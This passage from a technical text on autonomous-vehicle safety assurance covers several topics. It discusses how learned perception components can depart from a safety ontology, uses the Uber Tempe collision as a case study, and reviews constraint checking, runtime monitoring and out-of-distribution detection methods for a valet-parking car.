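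It is not known whether the graph saves work. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues expect OntoGSN to reduce manual effort but did not measure this, and Novacek and colleagues support their platform with one use case but give no figures on time or errors. The valet study does not compare its ontology with an ordinary safety case. RACK's developers report that it loads 2.5 million triples in under 15 minutes, so the main burden is probably people's time rather than computing time. RACK's ontology is about 7,800 lines long, representatives of all the project teams met every two weeks to agree on changes to it, and many users needed help turning their evidence into triples. A controlled trial could give two teams the same assurance case with planted gaps, give only one team the graph, and compare the gaps they find and the hours they spend, including hours spent building the graph.

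## Finding where a learned component departs from the ontology

The safety argument for the valet car relies on the assumption that the detector performs equally well in all cases that fall under the same ontology concept. If testers measure a miss rate for half-visible pedestrians in at least 10.8 lux, engineers apply that rate to every half-visible pedestrian in such light. This assumption can fail in five ways, even if the assurance graph has no missing links.

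| Mismatch | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| **Missing concept:** the ontology lacks a concept that matters | Errors or incidents that no combination of existing concepts describes | Group similar errors and try to reproduce each group with a query; compare the vocabulary with operators' reports |
| **Merged concepts:** the component does not separate two concepts that the ontology separates | The label of one object keeps changing, or one class often receives the label of another | Count confusions for each pair of classes and label changes for each tracked object |
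| **Unnamed feature:** the component relies on something the ontology does not name | Performance changes although all the named conditions stay the same | Change that feature alone in pairs of images |
| **Misplaced threshold:** performance changes somewhere other than at the ontology's limit | The error rate jumps inside a class and hardly moves at its boundary | Plot the error rate against the measured value and retest on both sides of the jump |
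| **No point of attachment:** no intermediate output corresponds to a concept | The model turns camera images directly into a path or a brake command | List the model's outputs; probe its internal values or test the behaviour of the whole car |

### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with an automated driving system still in development. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's recordings.

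The system sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". It gave most objects a goal based on their class. For example, it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. It then predicted each object's path from its goal and earlier positions. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, and the system treated them as standing still.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
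|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
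| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software had no concept of a pedestrian crossing the road away from a crosswalk, so it could not assign anyone that goal. It could predict such a crossing only from the person's observed speed and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

People at Uber knew about such pedestrians. The test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met people crossing there. Their training covered the situation. An engineer who compared the operators' training material with the software's list of goals would have found the gap without any data analysis.

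The changing labels are a sign of merged concepts, since the system did not reliably separate a person pushing a bicycle from a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time the object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions, so it started again several times with an object that seemed stationary, although the pedestrian was walking steadily across the road. The label "bicycle" alone looks like a mild error, because the car should not hit a bicycle either.

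A rough calculation shows that a correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact would have left the car enough room to stop, provided it began braking immediately. The car was then about 50 metres away and travelling at about 20 metres per second. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it build up by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop. At 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software first placed the woman fully in the car's path, only a little over 20 metres remained. The software then suppressed braking for a second, as designed, to avoid reacting to false alarms.

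Recording an object separately from its class, as an ontology does, could be a simple remedy for the lost positions. In an A-Box, the object is an individual, such as o1, and its class is one fact about it, so replacing Vehicle(o1) with Bicycle(o1) leaves o1's recorded positions unchanged. Uber made a similar change after the crash, so that its software keeps an object's earlier positions when the class changes. It also added crossing a road outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for an object.

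NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* includes the result of a simulation Uber ran with its September 2018 software. Uber reported that this version would have classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version also contained other changes, so the simulation does not show how much either correction contributed. It also replays a case the developers already knew, so it provides little evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar one.

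The mismatches explain only part of the accident. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the system while she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving, might also have prevented the crash or reduced its severity.

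When a learned component merges two concepts, the merger needs correcting only if a requirement or a later component treats them differently. For example, a detector that cannot tell adults from children does harm if the planner assumes that children move less predictably. Engineers can check each pair of concepts that the component confuses against the requirements and the later components.

### Thresholds learned from simulation

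Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance trained decision trees for the valet system, using its behaviour in simulation to derive thresholds. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one measured value with a threshold, and training chooses the thresholds that best separate the outcomes. None of the learned thresholds matches those in the table, assuming the units are the same.

| Condition | Limits in the attribute table | Limits in the learned rules |
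|---|---|---|
| Vehicle lighting (lux) | 50 | 60.48; 107.18 |
| Visibility in fog (metres) | 60; 244; 805; 1,610 | 2,615.18; 4,828.34 |
| Rain (cm per hour) | 0.25; 0.77 | 1.84 |
| Speed (km/h) | 31; 60 | 43.79; 56.64 |

The rules have faults of their own, so they are not reliable evidence that the table's thresholds are all misplaced. Two of the rules conflict at 60 km/h on a dry day, which cannot happen in a decision tree because every input ends at exactly one answer. The most likely explanation is that a printing or export error dropped an upper limit. With that limit restored, the rule that excludes speeds above 43.79 km/h would apply only up to 56.64 km/h. This removes the contradiction but leaves a strange result, in which the car is inside its ODD at 40 km/h, outside at 50 and inside again at 60.

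The rule about light is also strange. When the sun is low and visibility is at most 4,828 metres, the car is inside the ODD if vehicle lighting is at most 60.48 lux and outside it if the lighting is brighter. This might describe a real effect, because headlights can dazzle a camera by reflecting off fog. However, another rule is backwards too. Above 56.64 km/h in heavy rain, the car is inside the ODD if visibility is at most 2,615 metres and outside it if visibility is greater.

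Perhaps someone swapped the two verdicts. Reversing them makes the rules for light and visibility sensible, but it puts the car outside its ODD at 40 km/h and inside it at 50 km/h, so neither reading makes sense of all the rules. Where visibility exceeds 4,828 metres, the printed rules give a verdict only if the car is travelling faster than 56.64 km/h in heavy rain, so they do not cover a clear, dry day. The study reports neither the number of traces nor the accuracy of the trees, so readers cannot tell whether the limits reflect the car's behaviour or a few unusual runs.

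Engineers can test a threshold more directly:

1. Record the measured value for every encounter, and not only its class.
2. Divide the range into narrow bands and calculate the miss rate in each, with a confidence interval.
3. Look for a change that persists across neighbouring bands.
4. Recalculate the limit on random resamples of the encounters. If it moves from 30 lux to 90, the data do not determine it.
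5. Collect new encounters on both sides of the limit, with the other conditions held constant.

Suppose the valet detector is tested on 1,000 pedestrians between 10.8 and 107.5 lux, which the attribute table treats as one class, and misses 21 of them, or 2.1%. Of the 100 pedestrians in light below 20 lux, it misses 12, or 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 20%. Of the other 900, it misses nine, or 1%. The detector's limit is near 20 lux, which can't be seen from the average for the class. Engineers can divide the class, restrict the ODD to brighter places or improve the detector in dim light. As with the miss rate, the ontology should record the limit with the model version.

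### Slices and clusters of errors

The measurement by light level is an example of testing by slice. It finds a misplaced threshold or a weak combination of known conditions, but testers can only form slices from concepts that someone has recorded. Automatic discovery of error clusters starts from the other end, with the errors:

1. Testers run the detector on labelled images and mark each encounter as found or missed.
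2. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, so that images with similar content have similar lists.
3. A clustering program groups nearby images and picks out the groups with a high miss rate.
4. A person, or a model that works with both images and text, describes what the images in a group have in common.
5. An engineer tries to reproduce the group with a query over the ontology's concepts.
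6. Testers collect new images that fit the description and measure the miss rate again.

If the query in step 5 succeeds, the ontology already has the concepts, and the cluster is a slice nobody had examined. If the query fails, the cluster may point to a missing concept or an unnamed feature.

Step 6 is necessary because the program selects groups for having many errors. If a detector misses 2% of pedestrians everywhere and is tested on 200 groups of 50 independent encounters, then on average between three and four groups will contain at least four misses by chance, a rate of 8% or more. Someone who looks at one of these groups will probably find something its images share, such as a yellow wall, and may add a useless concept to the ontology.

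The requirement for the valet detector may leave a relevant feature unnamed. It covers pedestrians who are at least half visible but does not specify which half. A parked car usually hides the legs, while a low-hanging sign may hide the head. A detector that relies on legs could do well on a test set full of people behind signs but badly on people behind parked cars, even if every image has the same occlusion value.

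Testers can check this with paired images. They photograph or simulate the same person in the same place and light, once with only the upper half visible and once with only the lower half. Suppose that in 22 of 300 pairs, the detector finds the person in only one image, and that in 20 of those 22 it is the image showing the lower half. If the visible half made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 8,000 times. The engineers should then add the visible part of the body to the ontology and divide the requirement accordingly.

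Explanation methods can suggest which feature to vary. Vonderhaar and colleagues distinguish methods that change the input and observe the output from methods that use the model's internal workings. Either may produce a heatmap of the image regions that influenced a decision. Vonderhaar and colleagues caution that such an explanation describes one decision and gives no guarantee about the next. A heatmap that highlights legs is therefore only a reason to run the paired test, which provides evidence of whether the component relies on legs.

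### Reasoning shortcuts

Some models have intermediate outputs named after concepts in the ontology. In a neuro-symbolic model, for example, a neural network derives concepts from the image, and logical rules derive the decision from those concepts. The names may be misleading, so matching such a model to an ontology may be harder than it seems.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain this with a car that learns when to stop. The rule is

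pedestrian ∨ red_light → stop

where ∨ means "or". During training, the network receives images and the correct decisions, but no labels for the two concepts. Its output "red_light" may come to respond to pedestrians as well as red lights. The car still stops whenever it should, so the training procedure has no error to correct. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, a correct decision reached through concepts with the wrong meaning.

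Correct decisions show little about whether the outputs match their names. An image can contain a pedestrian, a red light, both, or neither. If it contains neither, both outputs must be off for the car to go. In each of the other three cases, three combinations make the car stop: the pedestrian output alone, the red-light output alone, or both. If the network can set the two outputs jointly, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to use them that always give the right decision, but both outputs match their names in only one of them.

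The shortcut becomes dangerous when the rule changes. In the paper's example, an emergency vehicle may pass a red light if no pedestrian is on the road. If the network reports a pedestrian as "red_light", the rule allows the vehicle to drive on. A formal proof that the vehicle always stops when the pedestrian output is on would not help, because it doesn't show that the output is on whenever a pedestrian is present.

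Training on emergencies as well would remove much of the ambiguity. If the vehicle must also stop for pedestrians in an emergency, only 4 of the 27 possibilities still give the right decision every time. In all four, the pedestrian output is correct, and the red-light output can be wrong only when a pedestrian is present. In general, an ontology constrains a concept's meaning in the network only as far as the training decisions depend on that concept.

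Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to four factors: the rules, the coverage of the training data, the range of functions the network can learn, and the training objective. High accuracy on the training data cannot rule shortcuts out, and high accuracy on ordinary test data may not either. Concept labels make shortcuts much easier to detect and prevent, but are usually unavailable. Marconato and colleagues consider finding effective remedies that don't need extensive labelling an open problem. For the valet detector, the precaution that takes the least effort is to label pedestrians and occlusion directly on at least part of the test set, and check those outputs separately from the braking decision.

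### Probes and vision-language models

Most detectors have no output for "half hidden" or "dim light". To find out whether such a concept is present in a detector's internal values, engineers can train a probe:

1. They choose images with and without the concept, and match the two groups in other respects.
2. They run the detector and record the values in one of its layers.
3. They train a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the concept from those values.
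4. They test the probe on new images, including ones from other garages.
5. They alter the internal values that the probe uses and check whether the detector's output changes.

The matching in step 1 guards against a common mistake: if most half-hidden people in the images stand in dim light, a probe for occlusion may respond to brightness instead. Accuracy also needs a baseline, because if 10% of the people are half hidden, a probe that always outputs "not hidden" is right in 90% of cases.

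Step 5 is needed because a successful probe shows that the internal values contain information about occlusion, but not that the detector uses it. If altering the values does not change the output, the concept has little to do with the detector's decisions. If the output does change, the alteration may have disturbed other information too, so engineers need to compare it with random alterations of the same size. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the network may represent the concept in a form that a simple classifier cannot read.

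Testers can use a vision-language model to check concepts without examining the detector's internals. The model is trained on images with accompanying text, so it can score how well an image fits a phrase such as "a person pushing a bicycle". Testers can use these scores to find images for a new slice, describe a cluster of errors, or look for people the detector missed.

The scores are less useful for rare concepts. Suppose 1% of images show a person pushing a bicycle, and the vision-language model correctly classifies 95% of the images that show one and 95% of those that don't. Only about 16% of the images it selects will show such a person. If the detector misses 20% of people pushing bicycles and 2% of everyone else, its miss rate on the selected images is about 4.9%, far below the 20% for people pushing bicycles. A person therefore has to check the selection before anyone uses the result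 in an assurance case. The vision-language model is itself a learned component and may fail on the same kinds of images as the detector, especially if both were trained on similar images.

*Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (2025) proposes building such concepts into the perception system through scene graphs, which record the objects in an image and the relations between them. A relation such as "pedestrian behind van" would correspond directly to an A-Box entry. The paper reports feasibility studies in simulators and on real data, but finds large models difficult to run in a moving vehicle because they need a lot of computing power and reaching a remote server takes time. It recommends training smaller scene-graph models on driving data. Those models would need the same checks for missing and merged concepts as any other detector.

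### Logical constraints on outputs

Engineers can also check a component's outputs against statements in the ontology that always hold. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, wrote 243 such constraints for a dataset of 22 driving videos. Each box around a road user or traffic light can have any of 41 labels for the agent, its action and its location. One constraint is

¬Red_Light ∨ ¬Green_Light

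which states that a traffic light is not red and green at once. Most of the constraints, 214, exclude a pair of labels in this way. Others state, for example, that anything crossing the road is a pedestrian or a cyclist. Together they reduce about 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels to about 5 million.

Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only constraints that held for every labelled box in the dataset. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because people do not always do so. Assuming that they do proved dangerous in Tempe. They also dropped the constraint that nothing can move towards and away from the car at once, because some labels violated it. Those labels were wrong, so checking constraints can also help improve a dataset's labels.

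They then trained six networks and counted a label as predicted if its score exceeded a threshold. At every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, more than 90% of the predictions violated at least one constraint. Many of these violations may be missing labels rather than contradictions. A prediction with no labels violates exactly two constraints, which require every box to have an agent and every agent except a traffic light to have a location. The networks also averaged roughly two violations per prediction, and at the highest threshold, where the fewest labels remain, 99% of the predictions violated a constraint. All six networks did predict lights that were red and green at once, but the overall percentage does not show how often.

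The group used the constraints in two ways. One adds a penalty during training:

penalty = α · Σᵢ (1 − t(rᵢ))

Here t(rᵢ) measures how far the scores satisfy constraint rᵢ, from 0 to 1, and α sets the weight of the penalty. If "red" scores 0.8 and "green" 0.7, one of the three versions of t tested gives 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44, so this constraint adds 0.56α to the penalty. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) continues this work on translating logic into numbers.

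The other way corrects the output afterwards. A solver searches for the label changes that satisfy all the constraints with the lowest total penalty, which took about a thousandth of a second. The table shows the best results for one network, RCGRU, using a standard detection score from 0 to 100.

| Version | Score | Predictions that violate a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 30.78 | At least 92% |
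| Penalty in training | 31.78 | No significant reduction |
| Correction that changes the fewest labels | 30.56 | None |
| Correction that prefers to change unreliable labels | 30.78 | None |
| Penalty and weighted correction | 31.81 | None |

The penalty improved the score but did not make the network obey the constraints. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, describes a traffic-sign classifier whose developers extract rules about shape and colour and build them into the training penalty. It concludes that such methods keep perception consistent with the rules. The ROAD-R results conflict with this conclusion and suggest that only the correction step guarantees consistency. The penalty's gain was also small, at one point in the best of several settings.

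Consistent outputs can still be wrong. If a traffic light is green but the scores are 0.8 for "red" and 0.7 for "green", a correction may remove "green" and keep "red". Similarly, if a valet detector labels one object both "pedestrian" and "vehicle", removing "pedestrian" satisfies the constraint but may stop the car from braking. Safety engineers should therefore base the penalty for each change on the harm it could cause as well as on how reliable each label usually is.

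These constraints also apply to only one box in one image at a time. They would not have caught the changing labels in Tempe, because labeling an object "vehicle" in one frame and "bicycle" in the next breaks none of them. They cannot flag a person whom the detector misses completely, because there is no box to check. An additional constraint over time could flag an object that changes class several times in a second.

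*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) addresses the narrower question of whether small changes to an image can make a network violate constraints that it satisfied before. The tests use selected ROAD-R frames and five sizes of change. A violation would show that the network's consistency is fragile, but a network that still satisfies the constraints may have the wrong labels.

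### End-to-end driving models

An end-to-end model turns sensor data into a planned path or control commands within one trained network. It may have no "pedestrian" output to which engineers could attach the valet requirement. The ontology can still describe the situation before the model acts and the car's behaviour afterwards. Testers can place a half-visible pedestrian in the car's path in dim light, record whether the car stops, and sort the results by slice as before.

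This supports a requirement on the whole car but does not separate the detector's responsibilities from the planner's. Testers can see that the car slows beside a parked van, but the reason might be the van, the narrow lane or the dark floor, so they have to vary these one at a time. If the car hits someone, they cannot easily tell whether the model failed to detect the person or chose the wrong path.

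Developers have tried to restore a connection at different points. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and applies symbolic rules to its final action while the car drives. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning* (2026) criticises the general practice of applying rules to a finished output, because the rules then cannot influence how the network produces the path. In its design, a logic solver first makes a discrete decision, which guides the part of the network that draws the path.

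If a model cannot be retrained, a guard on its final action is the practical choice. The guard is also a small piece of software that engineers can check by ordinary methods. A rule that guides the path from the start may produce smoother driving, but the network still generates the final path, so testers have to confirm that the path follows the rule's decision.

Both designs need facts to reason about. For example, to enforce a rule that the car must not accelerate while a pedestrian is within the safety distance, the guard needs a report of the pedestrian. If a separate detector provides it, the requirement on missed pedestrians applies to that detector, and the ontology can again be linked to a specific component. If the report comes from an extra output of the end-to-end model, engineers have to check that the output responds to pedestrians and not to something that usually accompanies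 them. If nothing reports pedestrians, the guard can enforce only rules about the car itself, such as its speed limit.

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) arranges such methods by the assurance they provide. Networks trained without stated requirements are at one end and need external validation. Networks whose structure guarantees a requirement are at the other end, and methods that use penalties and constraints during training lie in between. The paper warns that formal verification of neural networks often depends on simplified assumptions or heavy computation. A structural guarantee is strong for a property such as "never command more than 10 km/h", but building in "stop for every pedestrian" the same way would first require defining a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

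### Whether input-output tests are enough

Some engineers would skip most of the work on internal concepts because a safety requirement limits what the detector reports or what the car does, not the network's internal values. In their view, if the detector finds 99.99% of pedestrians, it does not matter whether it recognizes them by their legs, their outlines or something that has no name. Salay and Czarnecki's tally of ISO 26262 methods supports this position, since nearly all the testing methods still work on a component whose internals are unreadable, as long as it has a specification.

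The opposing argument is that a test result covers only the conditions in the test, and engineers need a reason to apply it to other conditions. Two detectors might have the same miss rate even though one relies on legs and the other on heads and shoulders. If a garage operator installs knee-high barriers, the detector that relies on legs may fail, but engineers could not predict from the earlier miss rates which detector would keep working. The shortcut described by Marconato and colleagues poses the same problem, because the correct and incorrect uses of "red_light" lead to the same decisions until the rule changes.

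This objection is sound, but internal evidence does not fully resolve it. A probe for heads and shoulders is itself a classifier tested on a limited set of images. To rely on it in the garage with barriers, engineers must assume that it still works there and that the detector still uses the same information. This replaces one extrapolation with another that may be easier to check.

Engineers have more need of evidence about what a detector relies on when operating conditions can drift further from the test conditions. In a closed garage with fixed lamps and a speed limit of 10 km/h, testers can cover most of the relevant combinations, so input-output tests can provide nearly all of the evidence. Westhofen and colleagues describe urban traffic as an open context, in which new classes of road user and new behaviours can appear without warning. No test set can sample those in advance, so input-output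 tests provide less of the evidence on city streets.

Internal evidence is most useful for choosing the next test. If probes and heatmaps suggest that the valet detector depends on legs, the team knows to test it on pedestrians behind knee-high barriers before an operator installs any. The assurance case should include the test result as evidence and record the finding about legs as an assumption that the lower half of a pedestrian is visible. The team must then either make sure the garage satisfies that assumption or retrain the detector until it no longer depends on legs.

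## Monitoring in operation and revising after changes

A garage operator can install knee-high barriers, change the lamps or let in delivery robots long after the engineers have finished testing. While the valet car drives, its software therefore has to check whether the assumptions behind the tests still hold. This check involves three separate questions.

| Question | What the software compares | Example of a "no" in the garage |
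|---|---|---|
| Are conditions inside the ODD? | Measured light, weather and speed with the ODD's limits | Some lamps fail and the light drops to 5 lux |
| Does the observed scene fit the ontology? | Detected objects and their relations with the classes and axioms | A "pedestrian" moves at 40 km/h, or a tracked object fits no class |
| Is the detector reliable here? | Current conditions or images with the detector's test record or training data | The light is 15 lux, which the ODD permits, but the detector misses 12% of pedestrians below 20 lux |

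A car can be inside its operational design domain (ODD) and still have an unreliable detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training images may contain too few examples for the model to learn it. The model may also fail to learn a sign because of how its developers trained it.

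### Checking the conditions and the scene

The ODD check is the simplest. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance assign each attribute a value for a given time and place, and a program compares it with the limits. The check needs no reasoner, but it needs a rule for missing readings, since the program can't tell whether an unknown light level is inside the ODD. The cautious rule treats it as outside. The check also needs a margin, or a reading that hovers around the 10.8 lux limit would repeatedly stop and restart the car.

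To check the scene, a program has to turn perception results into A-Box facts and reason over them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval Relevance*, do this to advise a planner, but a monitor could use the same steps:

1. Perception software lists the nearby objects with their positions and speeds.
2. An adapter enters each object as an individual, keeps its identifier from frame to frame, and adds simple relations such as relative position.
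3. The reasoner Pellet applies 177 if-then rules until nothing new follows. Of these rules, 39 conclude that one road user endangers another, and they cover 27 types of risk.

Under one rule, if another vehicle brakes suddenly for no visible reason, the system infers that something out of view may be crossing in front of it. In the paper's example, a pedestrian is hidden from the car's camera, and the system brakes hard. A version that retrieves rules by their similarity to the scene brakes only gently.

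The group tested the planner on 387 scenes, using a collision score where 100 is best. The planner scored 90.29 with the reasoner's results, 87.53 with the best similarity search and 86.22 with no risk information. These scores measure planning, not how many dangerous scenes a monitor would catch.

A monitor would also have to flag contradictions and objects without a class. As with the costumed pedestrian, an empty result would not prove that the scene is safe. Speed is another concern, since Pellet already needed a lot of time and memory on the recorded traffic in the A.U.T.O. tests.

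### The valet study's Bayesian network

For the detector's reliability, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use a Bayesian network. This is a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows mark direct influences. Each node has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes that point to it. The probability of a complete set of values is the product of the matching table entries:

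P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The network is built from the fault tree. Each event becomes a node, with the hazard as the final node, and each link from cause to effect becomes an arc. The "and" and "or" gates become probability tables. Operating conditions such as weather are added as further nodes.

The study multiplies the probabilities of an "and" gate's causes, which is correct only if the causes are independent. If fog can disable both the camera and the lidar, the product understates the chance that both fail. Engineers can avoid this by connecting both failures to a fog node and defining the gate so that the effect occurs exactly when all its causes do.

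While the car drives, the program enters the observed conditions e and calculates the probability of the quantity of interest q:

P(q | e) = P(q, e) / P(e)

A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. The table gives the probability that the valet detector meets its requirement.

| | Clear air | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | 99% | 90% |
| Dim | 85% | 50% |

Suppose fog occurs in 10% of encounters and dim light in 20%, independently. Before any reading, the probability is 94.8%. A reading of dim light lowers it to 81.5%, and adding a reading of fog lowers it to 50%, which is the entry in the table. The network is useful for combining known conditions with unknown ones, but once it has a reading for every condition, its result is only as accurate as that entry.

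In the study, experts set most of the initial entries, and engineers can refine them with simulation traces or operating data. The study estimates the model's own uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the detector several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs differ. Hodge and colleagues caution that such approximations are insufficient for most safety-critical monitoring during operation, but can help in verification and in systems with low safety demands.

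Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance attach the resulting scores to points in the safety argument where evidence supports a claim. Their proof of concept runs in the driving simulator CARLA. A script changed the weather during the drive, and the network calculated a confidence score from the weather, road type and speed. The study does not report whether the detector missed more pedestrians when the score was low, which an engineer would need to know before using the score to control the car.

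### Separate estimates for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, base their estimates on counts. They divide the ODD into situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk, and keep a separate record of the detector's successes and failures in each. From r successes and s failures, they calculate three numbers that add up to 1:

- belief b = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief d = s / (r + s + 2)
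- uncertainty u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The estimated success rate is b + a·u, where a is the rate assumed without data, here 0.5. The 2 is the fixed weight given to that assumption, so the assumption matters less as the data grow.

The group trained the detector YOLOv12 on the driving dataset BDD100K and tested it on labelled images. The results for people were:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Uncertainty | Estimated recall |
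|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.0001 | 0.653 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.0005 | 0.650 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 0.005 | 0.581 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.083 | 0.250 |

The pooled figure hides the poor result in fog. But with only 22 people in that situation, a standard 95% confidence interval for the recall runs from about 8% to 45%, even if the observations are independent, and they may not be, because the people may come from a few images. The figures also count distant and heavily hidden people the same as someone directly in front of the car, a limitation Herd and colleagues acknowledge.

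If the car is unsure of the situation, the method divides each observation among the possible situations according to their probabilities. With an 80% probability of clear air and 20% of fog, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 of a failure to the clear record and 0.2 to the fog record. This is reasonable if the probabilities are right. The researchers tested the effect of wrong probabilities by moving up to half of the clear-day observations into other situations. They concluded that such errors make the estimates less specific but not falsely precise.

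The formulas give a less reassuring result for fog. Moving just 1% of the clear-day observations into the fog group adds about 42 people to the 22 already there. This raises the estimated recall from 0.25 to 0.51, which is too high, and lowers its uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030.

The method also gives old observations as much weight as new ones. Suppose the valet detector has found 9,900 of 10,000 pedestrians in one situation, and then dirt on the lens reduces its recall to 80%. After another 500 pedestrians, the estimated recall is still about 98.1%. Engineers would need to give recent observations more weight or keep a separate short-term record.

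### Detecting unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs that differ from the training data. Hodge and colleagues divide these detectors into filters, which use the monitored model's own features, and wrappers, which add a separate algorithm. A simple filter raises an alarm when the highest probability that the model assigns to any class is low. A typical wrapper is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It usually reconstructs images better when they resemble its training data, so a large error suggests that the input differs from that data.

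A filter needs less computation, but its performance depends closely on the model it monitors. A wrapper can give a more independent result, but many wrappers work with only one model. The review does not identify a best method. It cites one comparison in which no technique was best across all datasets and models, and another in which 20 detection algorithms generally performed worse after training on images with wrong labels.

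The alarm threshold also matters. Hodge and colleagues recommend that engineers specify both the false-alarm rate and the proportion of correct detections, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". At ten frames per second, a 5% false-alarm rate per frame produces 30 false alarms a minute. The valet software could wait for several alarms in a row before acting, but it would then respond later to a real problem.

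An input's unfamiliarity does not determine whether it is dangerous. A pedestrian in an unusual green coat may be easy to detect, while a half-hidden person in dim light may resemble many training images that the detector handles badly. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "out of distribution" as a synonym for "unsafe".

Vision-language models can also serve as monitors. In one design in the review, Greer and Trivedi use the model CLIP to group driving images and flag those that fit no group. Engineers can describe the scenes of interest in ordinary language, for example as clear, bright, open roads. Fort and colleagues gave CLIP only the names of unfamiliar classes, and it recognised images close to the familiar ones with over 90% accuracy. They did not test it in a moving car.

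Another design monitors spatial relations between objects. Liu and colleagues cite work by Toledo and colleagues in which a vision-language model extracts these relations and a formal monitor checks safety properties over time. As with scene graphs, the relations can go directly into the A-Box, but the formal monitor cannot correct a relation that the vision-language model got wrong.

| Approach | Input while driving | Output | Published evidence |
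|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | Weather, road type, speed | Confidence score | Simulator demonstration without an accuracy figure |
| CUBICS | Situation and success or failure of each detection | Recall and uncertainty for each situation | Eight simulated situations; 24,650 labelled people |
| Out-of-distribution detector | Image or the model's internal values | Familiar or unfamiliar, often with a score | Results depend on the dataset and the model |
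| Vision-language monitor | Image and descriptions in words | Match with a description, or relations between objects | Over 90% accuracy in one image test |

For the valet car, the counts are the best starting point, because a closed garage has few situations and engineers can see where each estimate comes from. An out-of-distribution detector would also help find images that the situations do not describe.

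### When the monitor makes the same mistakes

Many monitors use the same camera to detect fog or pedestrians as the detector they are supposed to check. Suppose that, in 100 foggy encounters, a camera-based monitor misses the fog in 20 and the detector misses the pedestrian in 10. If the errors are independent, both fail in about two encounters. If the same low-contrast images cause both errors, the monitor may fail in all ten encounters where the detector misses the pedestrian, and the system would then assign high confidence to the detector despite the miss.

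The problem is worse for methods that learn from operation. CUBICS requires data on whether each detection succeeded, which human labels supplied in the published test. If a garage system relied on the detector's own list of pedestrians instead, the count would omit everyone the detector missed, and the detector's recall would always appear to be 100%.

Independent sensors work best for monitoring operating conditions. A light meter and a visibility sensor on the garage wall can measure brightness and fog without recognising any objects. Pedestrians are harder to check independently. A ceiling camera can see behind parked cars, but it may run a network trained on the same images as the car's detector. Lidar measures distance without relying on lamps, but fog can disturb both the lidar and the camera. Engineers should therefore measure how often two sensors fail together rather than multiply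 their separate failure rates.

The other response is a conservative default, which makes the car slow down or stop when information is missing. This has little downside in the garage. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, the valet car needs about 2.7 metres to stop from 10 km/h but only about 1.0 metre from 5 km/h. The default helps only if missing information triggers it, and if the monitor has wrongly recorded the lane as clear, the car keeps its speed. The default should therefore apply wherever no sensor has actually observed the area, such as the space behind a parked van.

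On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near her school, causing minor injuries (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Waymo stated that its system detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. If that account is right, better monitoring of the detector would not have prevented the collision, but a lower speed beside the parked car might have.

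On a public road, however, slowing or stopping can itself create hazards. Conservative defaults therefore work well in a low-speed garage, but on a road they are not enough on their own, and the system must rely more on independent sensing.

### What to recheck after a change

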